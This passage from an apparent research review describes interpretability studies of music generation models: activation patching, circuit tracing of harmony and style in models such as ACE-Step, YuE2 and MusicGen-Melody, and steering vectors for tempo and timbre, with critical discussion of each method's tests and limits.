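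Averaging over attributes favours layers that many attributes share. With ten attributes, a layer that carried 60% of the prompt's control over reggae and affected nothing else would average 0.06 and miss the threshold. The results for single attributes are therefore better evidence of sharing, and they show the same bands for vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genres. In ACE-Step, the averages also limit how strongly a layer outside the bands could control a single attribute. A layer that averages below 0.04 over ten attributes can have an impact of at most 0.4 on any one of them, unless it has negative impacts on others.

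The impacts of the functional layers add up to 0.78 in ACE-Step, 0.85 in Stable Audio Open and 0.84 in AudioLDM 2. If layers acted independently, these few layers would account for about four-fifths of the prompt's effect. Patching one layer at a time cannot confirm that, because it misses interactions between layers.

To check how many prompts the method needs, Staniszewski and colleagues repeated the ACE-Step selection on 200 random subsets of the pairs. With 34 pairs per attribute, the top two layers were always 7 and 8, and with 12 pairs they nearly always were. Their order was less stable. With 34 pairs, the top layer matched the full result in only about 65% of the subsets, which is surprising given the two layers' averages of 0.49 and 0.29. This check tests only for sampling noise, because a bias in the captions, rewriting method or scoring models would affect every subset.

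The number of clips needed is

$$\text{attributes} \times (\text{layers} + 2) \times \text{pairs} \times \text{seeds},$$

where the extra 2 covers the unpatched and fully switched clips. For ACE-Step with ten attributes and 34 pairs, this gives 10 × 26 × 34 × 8 = 70,720 clips. At 1.68 seconds per clip on an Nvidia GH200, that takes about 33 GPU hours. With all 230 pairs, the same formula gives 478,400 clips and about 223 hours. Anyone applying the method to a new model can probably start with the smaller set.

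### Steering every other layer

Patching one layer shows what that layer can do alone, but not whether the other layers could do the same job together. To test this, Staniszewski and colleagues computed difference-of-means steering vectors from prompts such as "fast song" and "slow song" and added them to the cross-attention outputs. They steered only the functional layers in one condition and every other layer in the second.

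Each condition's score is the area under a curve that plots how much closer the music came to the target description against how much the original clip changed. The curve follows both as steering strength rises, up to a fixed limit on the change. Zero means no gain, and a negative score means the attribute became weaker. The table gives the MuQ-based scores for adding piano or female vocals and for making the music faster or happier. These scores are most useful for comparing conditions within each model.

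| Attribute | AudioLDM 2, functional | AudioLDM 2, all others | Stable Audio Open, functional | Stable Audio Open, all others | ACE-Step, functional | ACE-Step, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.742 | 0.383 | 0.141 | −0.008 |
| Tempo | 0.300 | 0.201 | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| Mood | 0.089 | −0.130 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Female vocals | 0.304 | −0.045 | 0.153 | 0.030 | 0.029 | −0.002 |
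| Average | 0.406 | 0.031 | 0.334 | 0.158 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

On average, steering all the layers except the functional ones has almost no effect in AudioLDM 2. It achieves about a quarter of the functional layers' score in ACE-Step and nearly half in Stable Audio Open. In Stable Audio Open, therefore, steering works best in the functional layers but also works partly in the others.

Tempo is an exception in all three models when scored with MuQ, since the other layers reach more than half of the functional layers' score. When CLAP replaces MuQ, this holds only in ACE-Step (0.018 against 0.023). The other layers score 0.031 against 0.216 in Stable Audio Open and −0.007 against 0.067 in AudioLDM 2. It is therefore unclear whether tempo depends less on the functional layers than the other attributes do.

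A low score in this test can mean that steering failed to change the attribute or that it changed too much else. The earlier version of the paper reports the two separately for ACE-Step. For piano, steering the functional layers from one extreme to the other changed the MuQ similarity by 0.190, whereas steering the other 22 layers changed it by −0.016, so those layers gave no useful control. For vocal gender, steering the other layers changed the CLAP similarity nearly as much as steering the functional layers (0.145 compared with 0.174), but it altered the music much more overall. The Fréchet audio distance from the unsteered music was 1.406 with the other layers and 0.309 with the functional layers.

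A more direct test of necessity would give layers 7 and 8 the slow prompt during a fast run and check whether the music slows down. The steering test replaces the prompt with a computed direction, so it mainly shows where an outside intervention works.

Another comparison shows why layers shouldn't be chosen by how well they distinguish two prompts. AUSteer, a steering method from language-model research, selects individual numbers in the activations that consistently rise or fall between the two prompts in a pair. When Staniszewski and colleagues ran it so that it could select from all of ACE-Step's layers, 59% of the numbers it selected for piano were in layer 22 and only 2.4% were in layers 7 and 8. Restricting it to layers 7 and 8 raised its score from 0.049 to 0.102 for piano and from 0.032 to 0.104 for violin. Layer 22 evidently responds consistently to the word "piano", but changing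 its output does little to add piano to the music. For tempo, 48% of AUSteer's selections were already in layers 7 and 8, and the restriction slightly lowered the score, from 0.092 to 0.080.

No other group appears to have repeated the patching experiment on these models. A different method steers Stable Audio Open best from its early layers. This is consistent with the patching result, because a change made early in the network also passes through layers 12 to 14.

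### How image generators compare

Staniszewski and colleagues contrast the shared layers with image generators, where different layers control different kinds of content. Their main comparison is with *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), which gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. It found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, objects and facts (such as who holds an office) depend on layers starting at layer 6, and artistic style on layers starting at layer 8. In the larger SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, objects depend on layers starting at 15, and style and facts on layers starting at 45. It found no fixed location for facts in a third model, DeepFloyd, where the identity of the British monarch depends on layers starting at 6 and that of the US president on layers starting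 at 12.

Attributes are more separated by layer in these image models than in the music models, but they still overlap. Style and facts start at the same layer in SDXL, as do style and objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The two experiments also used different tests. To locate a painter's style, Basu and colleagues gave the selected layers a prompt without the painter's name and checked whether the style disappeared, which tests whether those layers are necessary for the style. Staniszewski and colleagues inserted the attribute instead, to test whether the layers are sufficient to produce it. These tests can give different results, so some of the difference between music and images may come from the method.

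*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), an earlier image study led by Staniszewski, is closer in design. It patched single attention layers to find the ones that determine the words written in an image, for instance on a sign. Patching those layers changed the writing, while the rest of the picture stayed close to the original. In SDXL, the effect was spread over more layers than in the other models.

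Architecture is another possible reason for the difference. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) compared three transformer-based image models. They measured how much the relevant words in a prompt added to the image at each block, then gave the highest-scoring blocks a generic prompt to check whether the content disappeared. The content depended on a narrow set of blocks in SANA and was more spread out in PixArt-α. The spread also varied within a category, such as artistic style. Removing Picasso's style from PixArt-α's images typically meant changing the prompt at 6 to 8 blocks, while removing Van Gogh's meant changing it at about 12.

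ACE-Step's band may be narrow more because of its linear transformer design, which it shares with SANA, than because of anything about music. The design can't be the whole explanation, since Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2 have other designs and also show a band. The attributes in the music experiment all describe a whole clip, so they are closer to the style of an image than to an object in one corner of it. The experiment did not test prompts for something at a particular point in the clip, such as a trumpet solo halfway through, which might depend on other layers.

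### Where text enters and where an attribute is represented

The patching results show which layers take in the prompt's information about an attribute, but they don't establish where the attribute is represented. When layer 8 of ACE-Step takes in "fast" from the prompt, it adds something to the residual stream that the remaining 16 layers can all use and develop. If giving layer 20 the fast prompt had no effect, that would mean layer 20 takes little information about tempo from the prompt. Its activations could still contain a detailed representation of the tempo, received through the residual stream.

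Staniszewski and colleagues chose cross-attention because it is the only place where text enters these models. They list as a limitation that they did not patch the residual stream, the self-attention layers or the feed-forward layers. Patching the residual stream would be harder to interpret, because copying all of it from a fast run into a slow one would transfer the fast run's melody and instruments as well as its tempo.

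Image research shows that the two questions can have different answers in the same model. Basu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, corrupting the prompt and then restoring the original activations at one layer at a time to see which layers bring the content back. They found information about styles, objects and facts spread widely across the U-Net. Changing the prompt at selected cross-attention layers instead pointed to a short run of layers. Both results can be right if the information enters at a few layers and then spreads.

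Prompts also leave many attributes open. "A samba song" does not specify a tempo, yet the model has to produce one. Swapping "fast" and "slow" in a prompt may not reveal where the model sets the tempo when the prompt doesn't. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied the equivalent problem in image generators. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labeled each person's gender with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations. The probes predicted it better from activations taken after self-attention than from those taken after cross-attention.

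Steering also worked better after self-attention than after cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance between the generated mix of genders and the intended mix was 0.564 without steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention, and 0.085 with steering after self-attention in the same blocks. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines what the prompt doesn't specify, by combining random features of the initial noise into a consistent picture. In fine-tuning, however, retraining the self-attention layers worked better than retraining the cross-attention layers for gender but worse for age and race.

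They also argue that a model uses different mechanisms to draw a man when the prompt specifies one than when it draws one by default. Probes distinguished the two cases with 62% accuracy for men and 71% for women, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because the probes may only have detected traces of the extra word in the prompt.

It isn't known whether music models set unspecified attributes in the same way. Steering layers 7 and 8 of ACE-Step changes the tempo of clips whose prompts don't mention tempo. Those layers are therefore a good place to override the tempo the model would otherwise produce, though that tempo may be set in other layers.

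*Melodia* provides direct evidence that self-attention in AudioLDM 2 carries musical information that cross-attention patching would miss. It kept the beat of a drum clip while turning the drums into a violin, by reusing the source clip's self-attention maps at layers 8 to 14. This is also a form of patching. The method runs the denoising process backwards from the source clip, saves the self-attention queries and keys at each step, and uses them while the model generates music from the new prompt.

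Varying which layers reuse the maps shows that they carry more than rhythm. When the researchers changed the mood of a clip without reusing any maps, the result differed from the source by 4.49 on LPAPS, where lower means closer. Reusing the maps at layers 8 to 14 reduced this to 2.61, and the music matched the new mood slightly better (a CLAP score of 0.34 against 0.31). Reusing them at all 16 layers reduced the difference to 1.07, but the music took on less of the new mood (a CLAP score of 0.28). In the drum example, reusing all the maps also preserved some of the original timbre. Self-attention can evidently preserve timbre and mood even when every cross-attention layer receives the new prompt. *Melodia* counts 16 layers in AudioLDM 2 where Staniszewski and colleagues count 64 cross-attention layers, so the layer numbers in the two studies cannot be compared directly.

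*Melodia* also tested the cross-attention maps, with nearly the opposite result. Classifiers could identify the instrument, style or mood from these maps with an average accuracy above 70%. But when the researchers inserted the source clip's cross-attention maps, the music was much the same as with the new prompt alone. This fits with the strong effects Staniszewski and colleagues found at some cross-attention layers, because they replaced the values as well as the keys. In the *Melodia* experiment, the values, which determine what each word contributes, still came from the new prompt.

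## Tracing harmony and style to individual components

Patching shows that layer 8 of ACE-Step takes in much of the prompt's information about tempo, but a layer is a large part of a network. In the part of YuE2 that writes scores, for example, each of the 28 layers has 16 attention heads and roughly 6,000 MLP neurons. Of three more detailed studies from late 2026, one follows a cadence through the layers of a symbolic model, another traces the connections that lead to a single chord, and the third selects neurons and heads that produce a musical style.

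### What a circuit is and how to test one

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, which the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some keep attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

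A layer claim says where an intervention has an effect. A circuit claim also says which parts of the layer matter, how they work together and that the model could do without the rest, so experiments can refute it in more ways. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit is sufficient. The researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives.
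- *Completeness* asks whether anything is missing. The researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should respond alike.
- *Minimality* asks whether each component is needed in at least some conditions.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, express faithfulness as a fraction:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

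Here $m$ measures how far the right answer leads the wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated as well. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the right answer leads by 0.55 in the full model, by 0.27 with only a circuit of 79 heads working, and by −0.14 with no heads working. The faithfulness is (0.27 + 0.14) / (0.55 + 0.14), or about 0.6, while a random set of about the same number of heads reaches only 0.06. With a larger circuit of 189 heads, the lead is 0.89, higher than in the full model, and the faithfulness is about 1.5. The lead grows because some of the ablated heads work against the right answer. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces what the full model does.

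The GPT-2 circuit alone keeps 87% of the full model's margin in favor of the correct name, but it fails some tests. Wang and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of heads and found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

The music studies use easier tests. They remove the selected components to see whether the behaviour depends on them, or add activity to them to see whether that induces the behaviour. The rest of the network keeps working during the second test, so success does not show that the circuit could produce the music alone. None of the three studies ran a circuit with everything else ablated.

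### One changed note in a Bach chorale

Silberschein and colleagues studied whole layers rather than heads, using pairs of prompts that differed by one note. The first prompt in each pair was the opening of a Bach chorale up to the end of a dominant chord (V), which normally leads back to the home chord (I). The second lowered the third of the dominant chord by a semitone. In C major, this changes G–B–D to G–B♭–D and removes the B that leads up to C. They made 184 pairs from major-key chorales and 91 from minor-key ones, and used Aria to generate three continuations of each. In the major-key chorales, changing the note reduced the share of cadences that resolved to the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

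They then copied the residual stream at the last position from the altered run into the original run, one layer at a time, and checked the first note the model generated. Suppose the original resolves to C major (C–E–G) and the altered version to A minor (A–C–E). An A counts as a success and a G as a failure, while C and E do not count because both chords contain them. Patching layers 0 to 5 had almost no effect. The success rate began to rise around layer 6 and kept rising in later layers.

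The growth in the later layers is expected. After the last layer, the residual stream at the last position completely determines the next token, so patching there must transfer the altered run's prediction. The onset is more informative, because it shows that the altered note begins to influence the last position around layer 6. Silberschein and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model computes harmony progressively from the middle layers onward. However, the first six layers may already process the chord at earlier positions, which the experiment did not patch.

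They also steered Aria toward other keys, more successfully than they had steered mode. They used the difference between a probe's weights for two keys as the steering direction and added it at layers 11 to 15. Without steering, 81% of the cadences resolved to the home chord. Steering toward the parallel minor (from C major to C minor) at strength 0.1 made 57% resolve to the minor home chord. Steering toward the relative minor (from C major to A minor) needed a strength of 0.15 and made only 32% resolve to that key's home chord. Silberschein and colleagues attribute the gap to the overlap between relative keys, which their probe also confused. For the parallel minor, steering layer 12 alone shifted 76 of 118 cadences toward the target key.

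Steering degraded the music modestly. Malformed notes appeared in 2.9% of the pieces steered toward the relative minor and in none of those steered toward the parallel minor. The Fréchet music distance from Bach's chorales, a counterpart of FAD for notes, rose from 80 to 85 for the relative minor and to 107 for the parallel minor, while the distance between Bach's chorales and his fugues is 196. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Silberschein and colleagues tried several steering strengths and reported the one with the strongest effect. They also compared steered music with unsteered music, not with music steered along random directions.

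### Following a chord change through the network

*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) traced connections between positions in two models that write ABC notation. ChatMusician has 7 billion parameters and began as a language model, while MuPT has 190 million and was trained only on music. Each test piece starts on the home chord, passes through other chords to the dominant, and returns home. In one folk tune in A major, the input contains the chords A, Bm and E, then stops just after the quotation mark that opens the next chord symbol. The correct next token is the letter A.

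To weigh the connections, they used a measure from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. At each layer, the attention heads send a vector $z$ from an earlier position to a later one, where it becomes part of a new total $y$. Its contribution is

$$\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1,\ 0\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. If $y$ is (3, 1) and $z$ is (2, 0), removing $z$ reduces the sum from 4 to 2, so the contribution is 2. If $z$ is (−1, 0), removing it raises the sum to 5, and the contribution is set at 0. The measure therefore ignores vectors that push against the total. Yu and Xia then divide the contributions by their sum, so that those arriving at one position in one layer add up to 1.

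An algorithm called Auto-Emergence selects the circuit from these weights. It comes from *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, which uses information flow to judge whether an answer is based on relevant evidence. The following example has invented weights, three layers and four tokens: A, Bm, E and the final quotation mark.

1. The algorithm starts at the quotation mark, where the model predicts the next chord, and lists every connection that arrives there. The strongest comes from E at layer 3, with a weight of 0.30, so it joins the circuit.
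2. This connection depends on what layers 1 and 2 computed at E. The algorithm therefore adds the connections that arrive at E in those layers to the list.
3. The strongest one left runs from A to E at layer 2 (0.25). It joins the circuit, and so does A. No token comes before A, so the list gains nothing.
4. Next come a direct connection from A to the quotation mark at layer 3 (0.20) and another from E at layer 2 (0.15).
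5. The next strongest runs from Bm to E at layer 1 (0.12). Every token is now in the circuit, so the algorithm stops.

The circuit contains 5 of the 18 possible connections. In this example, the model would combine the dominant E with information about the opening A, then pass the result to the position where it predicts the next chord.

Real inputs also contain melody notes, bar lines and a header. The algorithm runs until every token has joined, so it includes even those that hardly matter.

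To test whether each piece's circuit was necessary, Yu and Xia set the attention along all its connections to zero in every head. In ChatMusician the circuits contained 1.7% of the connections between positions, and cutting them made 83.2% of the previously correct predictions wrong. In MuPT they contained 5.3%, and cutting them made 88.3% wrong. Cutting the same number of random connections left the predictions almost unchanged.

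They also measured the *margin*, the lead of the correct letter over the best competing one. In ChatMusician, cutting the circuit reduced the margin by 2.52 more than cutting random connections did, which lowers the odds of the correct letter against its best rival about twelvefold. Cutting the circuit reduced the margin more than cutting random connections in 95.6% of the 963 folk tunes. The effect was weaker in MuPT, where the average difference was 1.07 and cutting the circuit reduced the margin more in 75.4% of the tunes.

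The table groups each circuit's connections by the kind of tokens they link. Yu and Xia cut the same number of connections from each group to make the comparison fair. The margin drops are again relative to random connections.

| Connections | Share of circuit, ChatMusician | Margin drop, ChatMusician | Share of circuit, MuPT | Margin drop, MuPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one chord symbol | 10.7% | 1.36 | 4.5% | 0.44 |
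| Between chord symbols | 6.7% | 0.56 | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| From chord symbols to other tokens | 8.2% | 0.57 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| From other tokens to chord symbols | 16.3% | 0.09 | 19.8% | −0.13 |
| Outside chord symbols | 58.0% | −0.05 | 67.8% | 0.02 |

More than half of each circuit lies outside the chord symbols, where cutting a connection does about as much damage as cutting a random one. The connections within chord symbols matter most. Yu and Xia suggest that both models first assemble a representation of each chord inside its own symbol and then use it to make the prediction.

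The random control matches the number of connections in the circuit but not their strength, and the tracing algorithm is designed to pick strong ones. Cutting equally strong connections from outside the circuit would be a better test of whether the tracing finds more than strong connections.

It is also unclear whether the circuit has much to do with harmony. The correct answer is always the home note, which already appears in the opening chord and the key in the header. A model could do well by repeating that letter, without representing the pull from dominant to home chord. Copying from the header would use connections from other tokens to chord symbols, and the table gives little evidence of that. But copying from the opening chord would use connections between chord symbols, as would a harmonic computation. Test pieces in which the dominant leads to a chord other than the home chord would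 help distinguish copying from harmonic computation.

Yu and Xia also tested MuPT on 98 four-part Bach chorales. Cutting the circuit's connections from the alto part reduced the margin by 0.16 more than cutting random ones, while cutting those from the bass reduced it by 0.24 less. A human analyst would normally look to the bass first, but the chord symbols in the input already name each root, so the model has little need to infer it from the voices.

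They did not use the circuits to change generated music. They acknowledge that the task is narrow, and that tracing each prediction separately does not yield one circuit, such as a list of heads, that all pieces share.

### Neurons and heads that carry style

In *Music Circuit*, Yu and colleagues selected one set of components per style and used it to steer complete songs. They generated pop, metal, funk, blues and country versions of the same lyrics with YuE2, and compared each style tag with an empty tag. Of 128 lyrics, they kept the 69 for which both CLAP and the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the style of all five versions. They used 54 of these to find the components and 15 to test them.

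YuE2 writes a score, then music tokens, then sound, so the style tag was first supplied to each stage separately. The score stage accounted for 76% of the tag's effect on the CLAP margin, the music-token stage for 23%, and the final rendering for almost none. The metre, tempo and key at the top of the score are enough to identify the style in 77% of cases. For example, YuE2 wrote 51 of the 69 metal songs in D♯ minor, a key few listeners would associate with metal, so style in this experiment includes the model's own tendencies.

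Yu and colleagues then found that the direction that represents a style changes as the score progresses. The direction at the start is nearly perpendicular to the later ones, and the neurons that contribute most to it are almost entirely different. They therefore averaged over positions, giving more weight to positions where the tag makes a bigger difference to the next token. They measured this difference by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the tag:

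$$\delta = \frac{\sum_p \text{KL}_p\,\Delta a_p}{\sum_p \text{KL}_p}$$

Here $\Delta a_p$ is the change in activations that the tag causes at position $p$. Suppose the tag changes a neuron's activation by 5 where the model predicts the key (KL 0.9) and by 1 at a bar line (KL 0.1). The weighted average is 4.6, whereas a plain average would be 3. The weighting matters because 5% of the positions account for 59% of the total KL.

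Finally, they ranked components by how far adding this change to them would push the residual stream along the style direction. The approach adapts *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used selected neurons and heads to control emotion in a language model's replies. Each score-stage circuit has 392 neurons and 168 heads, or only 0.23% of the neurons but more than a third of the heads. Yu and colleagues' term "sparse" therefore fits the neurons much better than the heads.

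The neurons also did better in the test of necessity. With the style tag present, setting them to zero moved the model's predictions about 80% as far from the original as removing the tag did, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected heads also changed the predictions, but so did zeroing random heads, and Yu and colleagues accept that this effect is not specific. When they instead added the style difference without a tag, only the selected components had much effect. Using 14 to 28 heads recovered most of the change in the predictions and using more recovered less, so the full set of 168 is much larger than needed, at least for this purpose.

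### What steering the circuit does to the songs

Yu and colleagues generated 150 songs with each method, one for each combination of 15 lyrics, five styles and two seeds. Only the prompt method used style text. Contrastive activation addition adds an averaged difference in activations at a single layer. A song counts as a hit if the judge picks the intended style.

| Method | Hits, CLAP | Hits, Gemini | Average length (seconds) |
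|---|---|---|---|
| No style tag | 30 | 30 | 53 |
| Style prompt | 113 | 111 | 66 |
| Random components | 34 | 33 | 58 |
| Circuit from the first score position | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Circuit from a plain average | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 118 | 120 | 177 |
| KL-weighted circuit | 133 | 126 | 84 |

The KL-weighted circuit beat the prompt mainly on metal and funk. The two were about even in the first 30 seconds, with 122 CLAP hits for the circuit and 123 for the prompt. In the middle 20 seconds the circuit led by 126 to 93, so steering seems to maintain the style better than prompting as the song goes on.

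The circuit did less well in a preliminary test with eleven listeners. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fit of the non-pop clips at 3.79 for the prompt, 3.63 for the circuit and 1.70 for the untagged songs. Asked for the closest match, they chose the prompt 27 times and the circuit 14 times. The gap in ratings was widest for funk, at 4.09 for the prompt and 3.18 for the circuit, although the circuit had 25 funk hits under CLAP and the prompt only 13. The test was too small to establish a difference between the two, but it is a reason to be cautious about the circuit's lead in the table. Yu and colleagues had also used CLAP and Gemini to choose the songs from which they built the circuit.

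A smaller comparison, on 70 songs, shows how much selecting components adds. Under CLAP, the circuit scored 65 hits. Adding the KL-weighted direction to the residual stream, without selecting any components, scored 60. Adding the weighted change to every neuron and head scored 56, and contrastive activation addition scored 52. The other three methods rank differently under Gemini, but the circuit still leads, with 58 hits against their 50 to 54. Much of the circuit's gain over contrastive activation addition under CLAP comes from the better direction, which also works when applied to whole layers.

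Steering at a strength of 0.5 made songs longer and sometimes prevented them from ending properly. Songs steered with the circuit averaged 84 seconds, and generation had to be cut off in 4 of the 150, compared with 23 for contrastive activation addition. In trials on 16 songs, a strength of 1.0 doubled the length of the scores and left three songs unfinished, and a strength of 2.0 corrupted every score header.

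The circuit also reproduced only some of the prompt's effects. Its scores were never in 6/8, a metre the blues prompt often produces, and about four in ten funk and blues scores kept the key of the untagged version. Its instrumentation changes were much closer to the prompt's, with distorted guitar and heavy drums for metal and pedal steel guitar and banjo for country. As with the prompt, the melody differed from the untagged one about as much as a new random sample would. The method therefore generates a new song in the chosen style, and Yu and colleagues leave restyling an existing score to future work.

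### Other contrasts, hidden backups and other music

A circuit can depend on the contrast that researchers use to find it. In an example from Ferrando and Voita, a language model completes a year with a later one, and whether the heads that compare numbers stand out depends on whether the contrasting prompt ends in "01" or "00". *Music Circuit* has a similar problem. When Yu and colleagues extended the method to vocal gender, the direction depended strongly on the exact words "male vocal" and "female vocal", and they do not claim that it is a general representation of vocal gender. Steering was also weak. Out of 64 attempts, the voice matched the target 32 times without gender text, 41 times with a gender prompt, and 34 to 41 times with the three versions of the circuit.

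The choice of examples also affects the resulting circuit. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of four standard language-model tasks and compared circuits from 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. They also showed that one circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. A circuit from mixed arithmetic and memory prompts scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, even though circuits from each task alone largely failed on the other. A "blues" circuit might likewise combine separate mechanisms for key, metre and guitar sound. That would fit the steering results, where the instruments changed much more reliably than the metre.

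Two circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits, so researchers need to check each case. On its own, the small overlap between YuE2's neurons at different positions would therefore be weak evidence that style changes as the score progresses. The steering results strengthen the case, because the circuit from the first position scored far fewer hits than the one that combined all positions.

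Backup components can hide the effect of removing a component. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss such backups. The eight known backup heads rank near the bottom when researchers remove one head at a time from the intact model, but near the top once the name movers are gone. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), part of this apparent repair comes from heads that already counteract the name movers in the intact model and do so less when the name movers are removed.

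Neither circuit study in music removed its circuit and then searched again for backups. Backups evidently did not preserve most of ChatMusician's and MuPT's predictions, so this omission matters less for the large effects than for the null results. For example, the tenor and bass connections in MuPT may look unimportant only because other connections carry the same information.

All three studies rely on Western tonal music. Silberschein and colleagues point out that Bach's chorales follow stricter harmonic rules than most music, and that their results may not hold for more chromatic pieces. Yu and Xia limit their claims in a similar way. The style study covers five popular genres and only songs that two automatic judges could recognise, so it leaves out ambiguous cases. It includes "Chinese traditional" only as a wrong answer for the judges to reject. The harmony experiments also assume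 music with chords, a home note and twelve pitch classes, so a raga or a maqam would need different contrasts and scores.

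## Changing tempo and timbre with directions taken from contrasting prompts

Yu and colleagues ranked thousands of neurons and heads before they could steer YuE2's style. A simpler method, which needs no ranking, takes the difference between the mean activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and adds it to the whole residual stream. *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (April 2025) tests this method on tempo (fast or slow) and timbre (bright or dark) in MusicGen-Melody. Facchiano and colleagues generated more than 20,000 clips for each attribute.

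### From two sets of prompts to one vector

Facchiano and colleagues had the language model GPT-o1 write 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music. One slow prompt asks for a "calm acoustic guitar tune with a gentle, soothing vibe", and a fast one describes a similar tune as energetic, lively and uplifting. A bright prompt asks for a "crisp and sparkling" electronic dance track, and a dark one asks for a "somber and muted" electronic dance track.

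Facchiano and colleagues ran every prompt through MusicGen-Melody and saved the activation at the end-of-sequence token. This token comes last in the prompt, so its activation can contain information from all the other tokens. It has an activation in every layer because the model runs the prompt through the same layers as the music. The model can also follow a supplied melody, but they left that input empty.

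The difference of means at layer $l$ is

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x \in \text{fast}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x \in \text{slow}} h^{(l)}(x),$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at that layer for prompt $x$. This gives one vector per layer, and reversing the subtraction gives the vectors for slow music.

Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common cancels out. If guitars appear equally often among the fast and slow prompts, the vector should contain little about guitars. Chance differences, such as a few extra choirs among the slow prompts, shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so an average over 10 prompts has about a third of the random variation of a single prompt, and an average over 100 has a tenth.

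That may be why small sets of prompts work well. Vectors from 10 prompts already shifted brightness clearly, and most of the further gain came by about 25 prompts. Facchiano and colleagues report this test only for timbre.

### One vector for every layer

During generation, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength $\lambda$. They added it in both of the runs that classifier-free guidance combines, and at every generation step, which worked better than steering only the first step. The vector comes from a position in the prompt but still changes the music when added at positions in the music, which suggests that the model uses similar directions for an attribute in both places.

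Facchiano and colleagues compared two ways of adding the vectors. The *all-to-all* strategy adds each layer's own vector to that layer, while the *one-to-all* strategy adds one layer's vector to every layer. They report that one-to-all steered the music more effectively and preserved its quality better, but they give no figures for the comparison. They attribute its success to the residual stream, a space that all layers write to, so a direction found at one layer often works at another.

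Another possible reason is that the layers' vectors overlap. Because the residual stream accumulates, $\Delta^{(2)}$ consists of $\Delta^{(1)}$ plus the difference the second layer adds. Adding both vectors in turn therefore adds the first difference twice, and by the last layer, the all-to-all strategy has added the earliest differences dozens of times. This amplification is unhelpful if the early differences mostly reflect the prompts' wording.

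One-to-all steering also accumulates, because it adds the same vector at every layer. MusicGen-Melody has 48 layers (Lan, Hsiao et al., *MusiConGen*, 2024). If the layers' own updates stayed the same, a strength of 1.25 would have added 20 times the vector to the stream by layer 16 and 60 times by the end. The effect on the music is much smaller than that, because the updates do change and the model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Still, a strength of 1.25 here isn't comparable to 1.25 in a method that steers one layer.

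### How far tempo and brightness moved

Facchiano and colleagues tested the vector from each layer on 50 neutral prompts and measured the change in tempo or spectral centroid. Vectors from layers 10 to 18 worked best for both attributes (one figure caption gives the range as 10 to 16). They chose the layer 16 vector for tempo, the layer 10 vector for timbre, and a strength of 1.25, then tested these settings on 50 new prompts.

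| Steering toward | Without steering | With steering | Change | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 134.5 beats per minute | 85.9 | −36% | 6.76 |
| Fast | 134.5 beats per minute | 176.0 | +31% | 4.64 |
| Bright | 1,799 Hz | 2,161 | +20% | 1.78 |
| Dark | 1,799 Hz | 1,077 | −40% | 3.49 |

These are large changes. A fall from 134.5 to 85.9 beats per minute is a change from a brisk dance tempo to a ballad tempo. The effect also appeared with new prompts, so it is unlikely to come from choosing settings that happened to suit the first 50, although the two sets of prompts had a similar structure.

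No random vector of the same length was tested, so it is unclear how much of the change any disturbance of that size would cause. The opposite effects of the fast and slow vectors partly make up for this, because if steering had only damaged the music and made the beat tracker unreliable, both vectors would probably have shifted the tempo estimate in the same direction.

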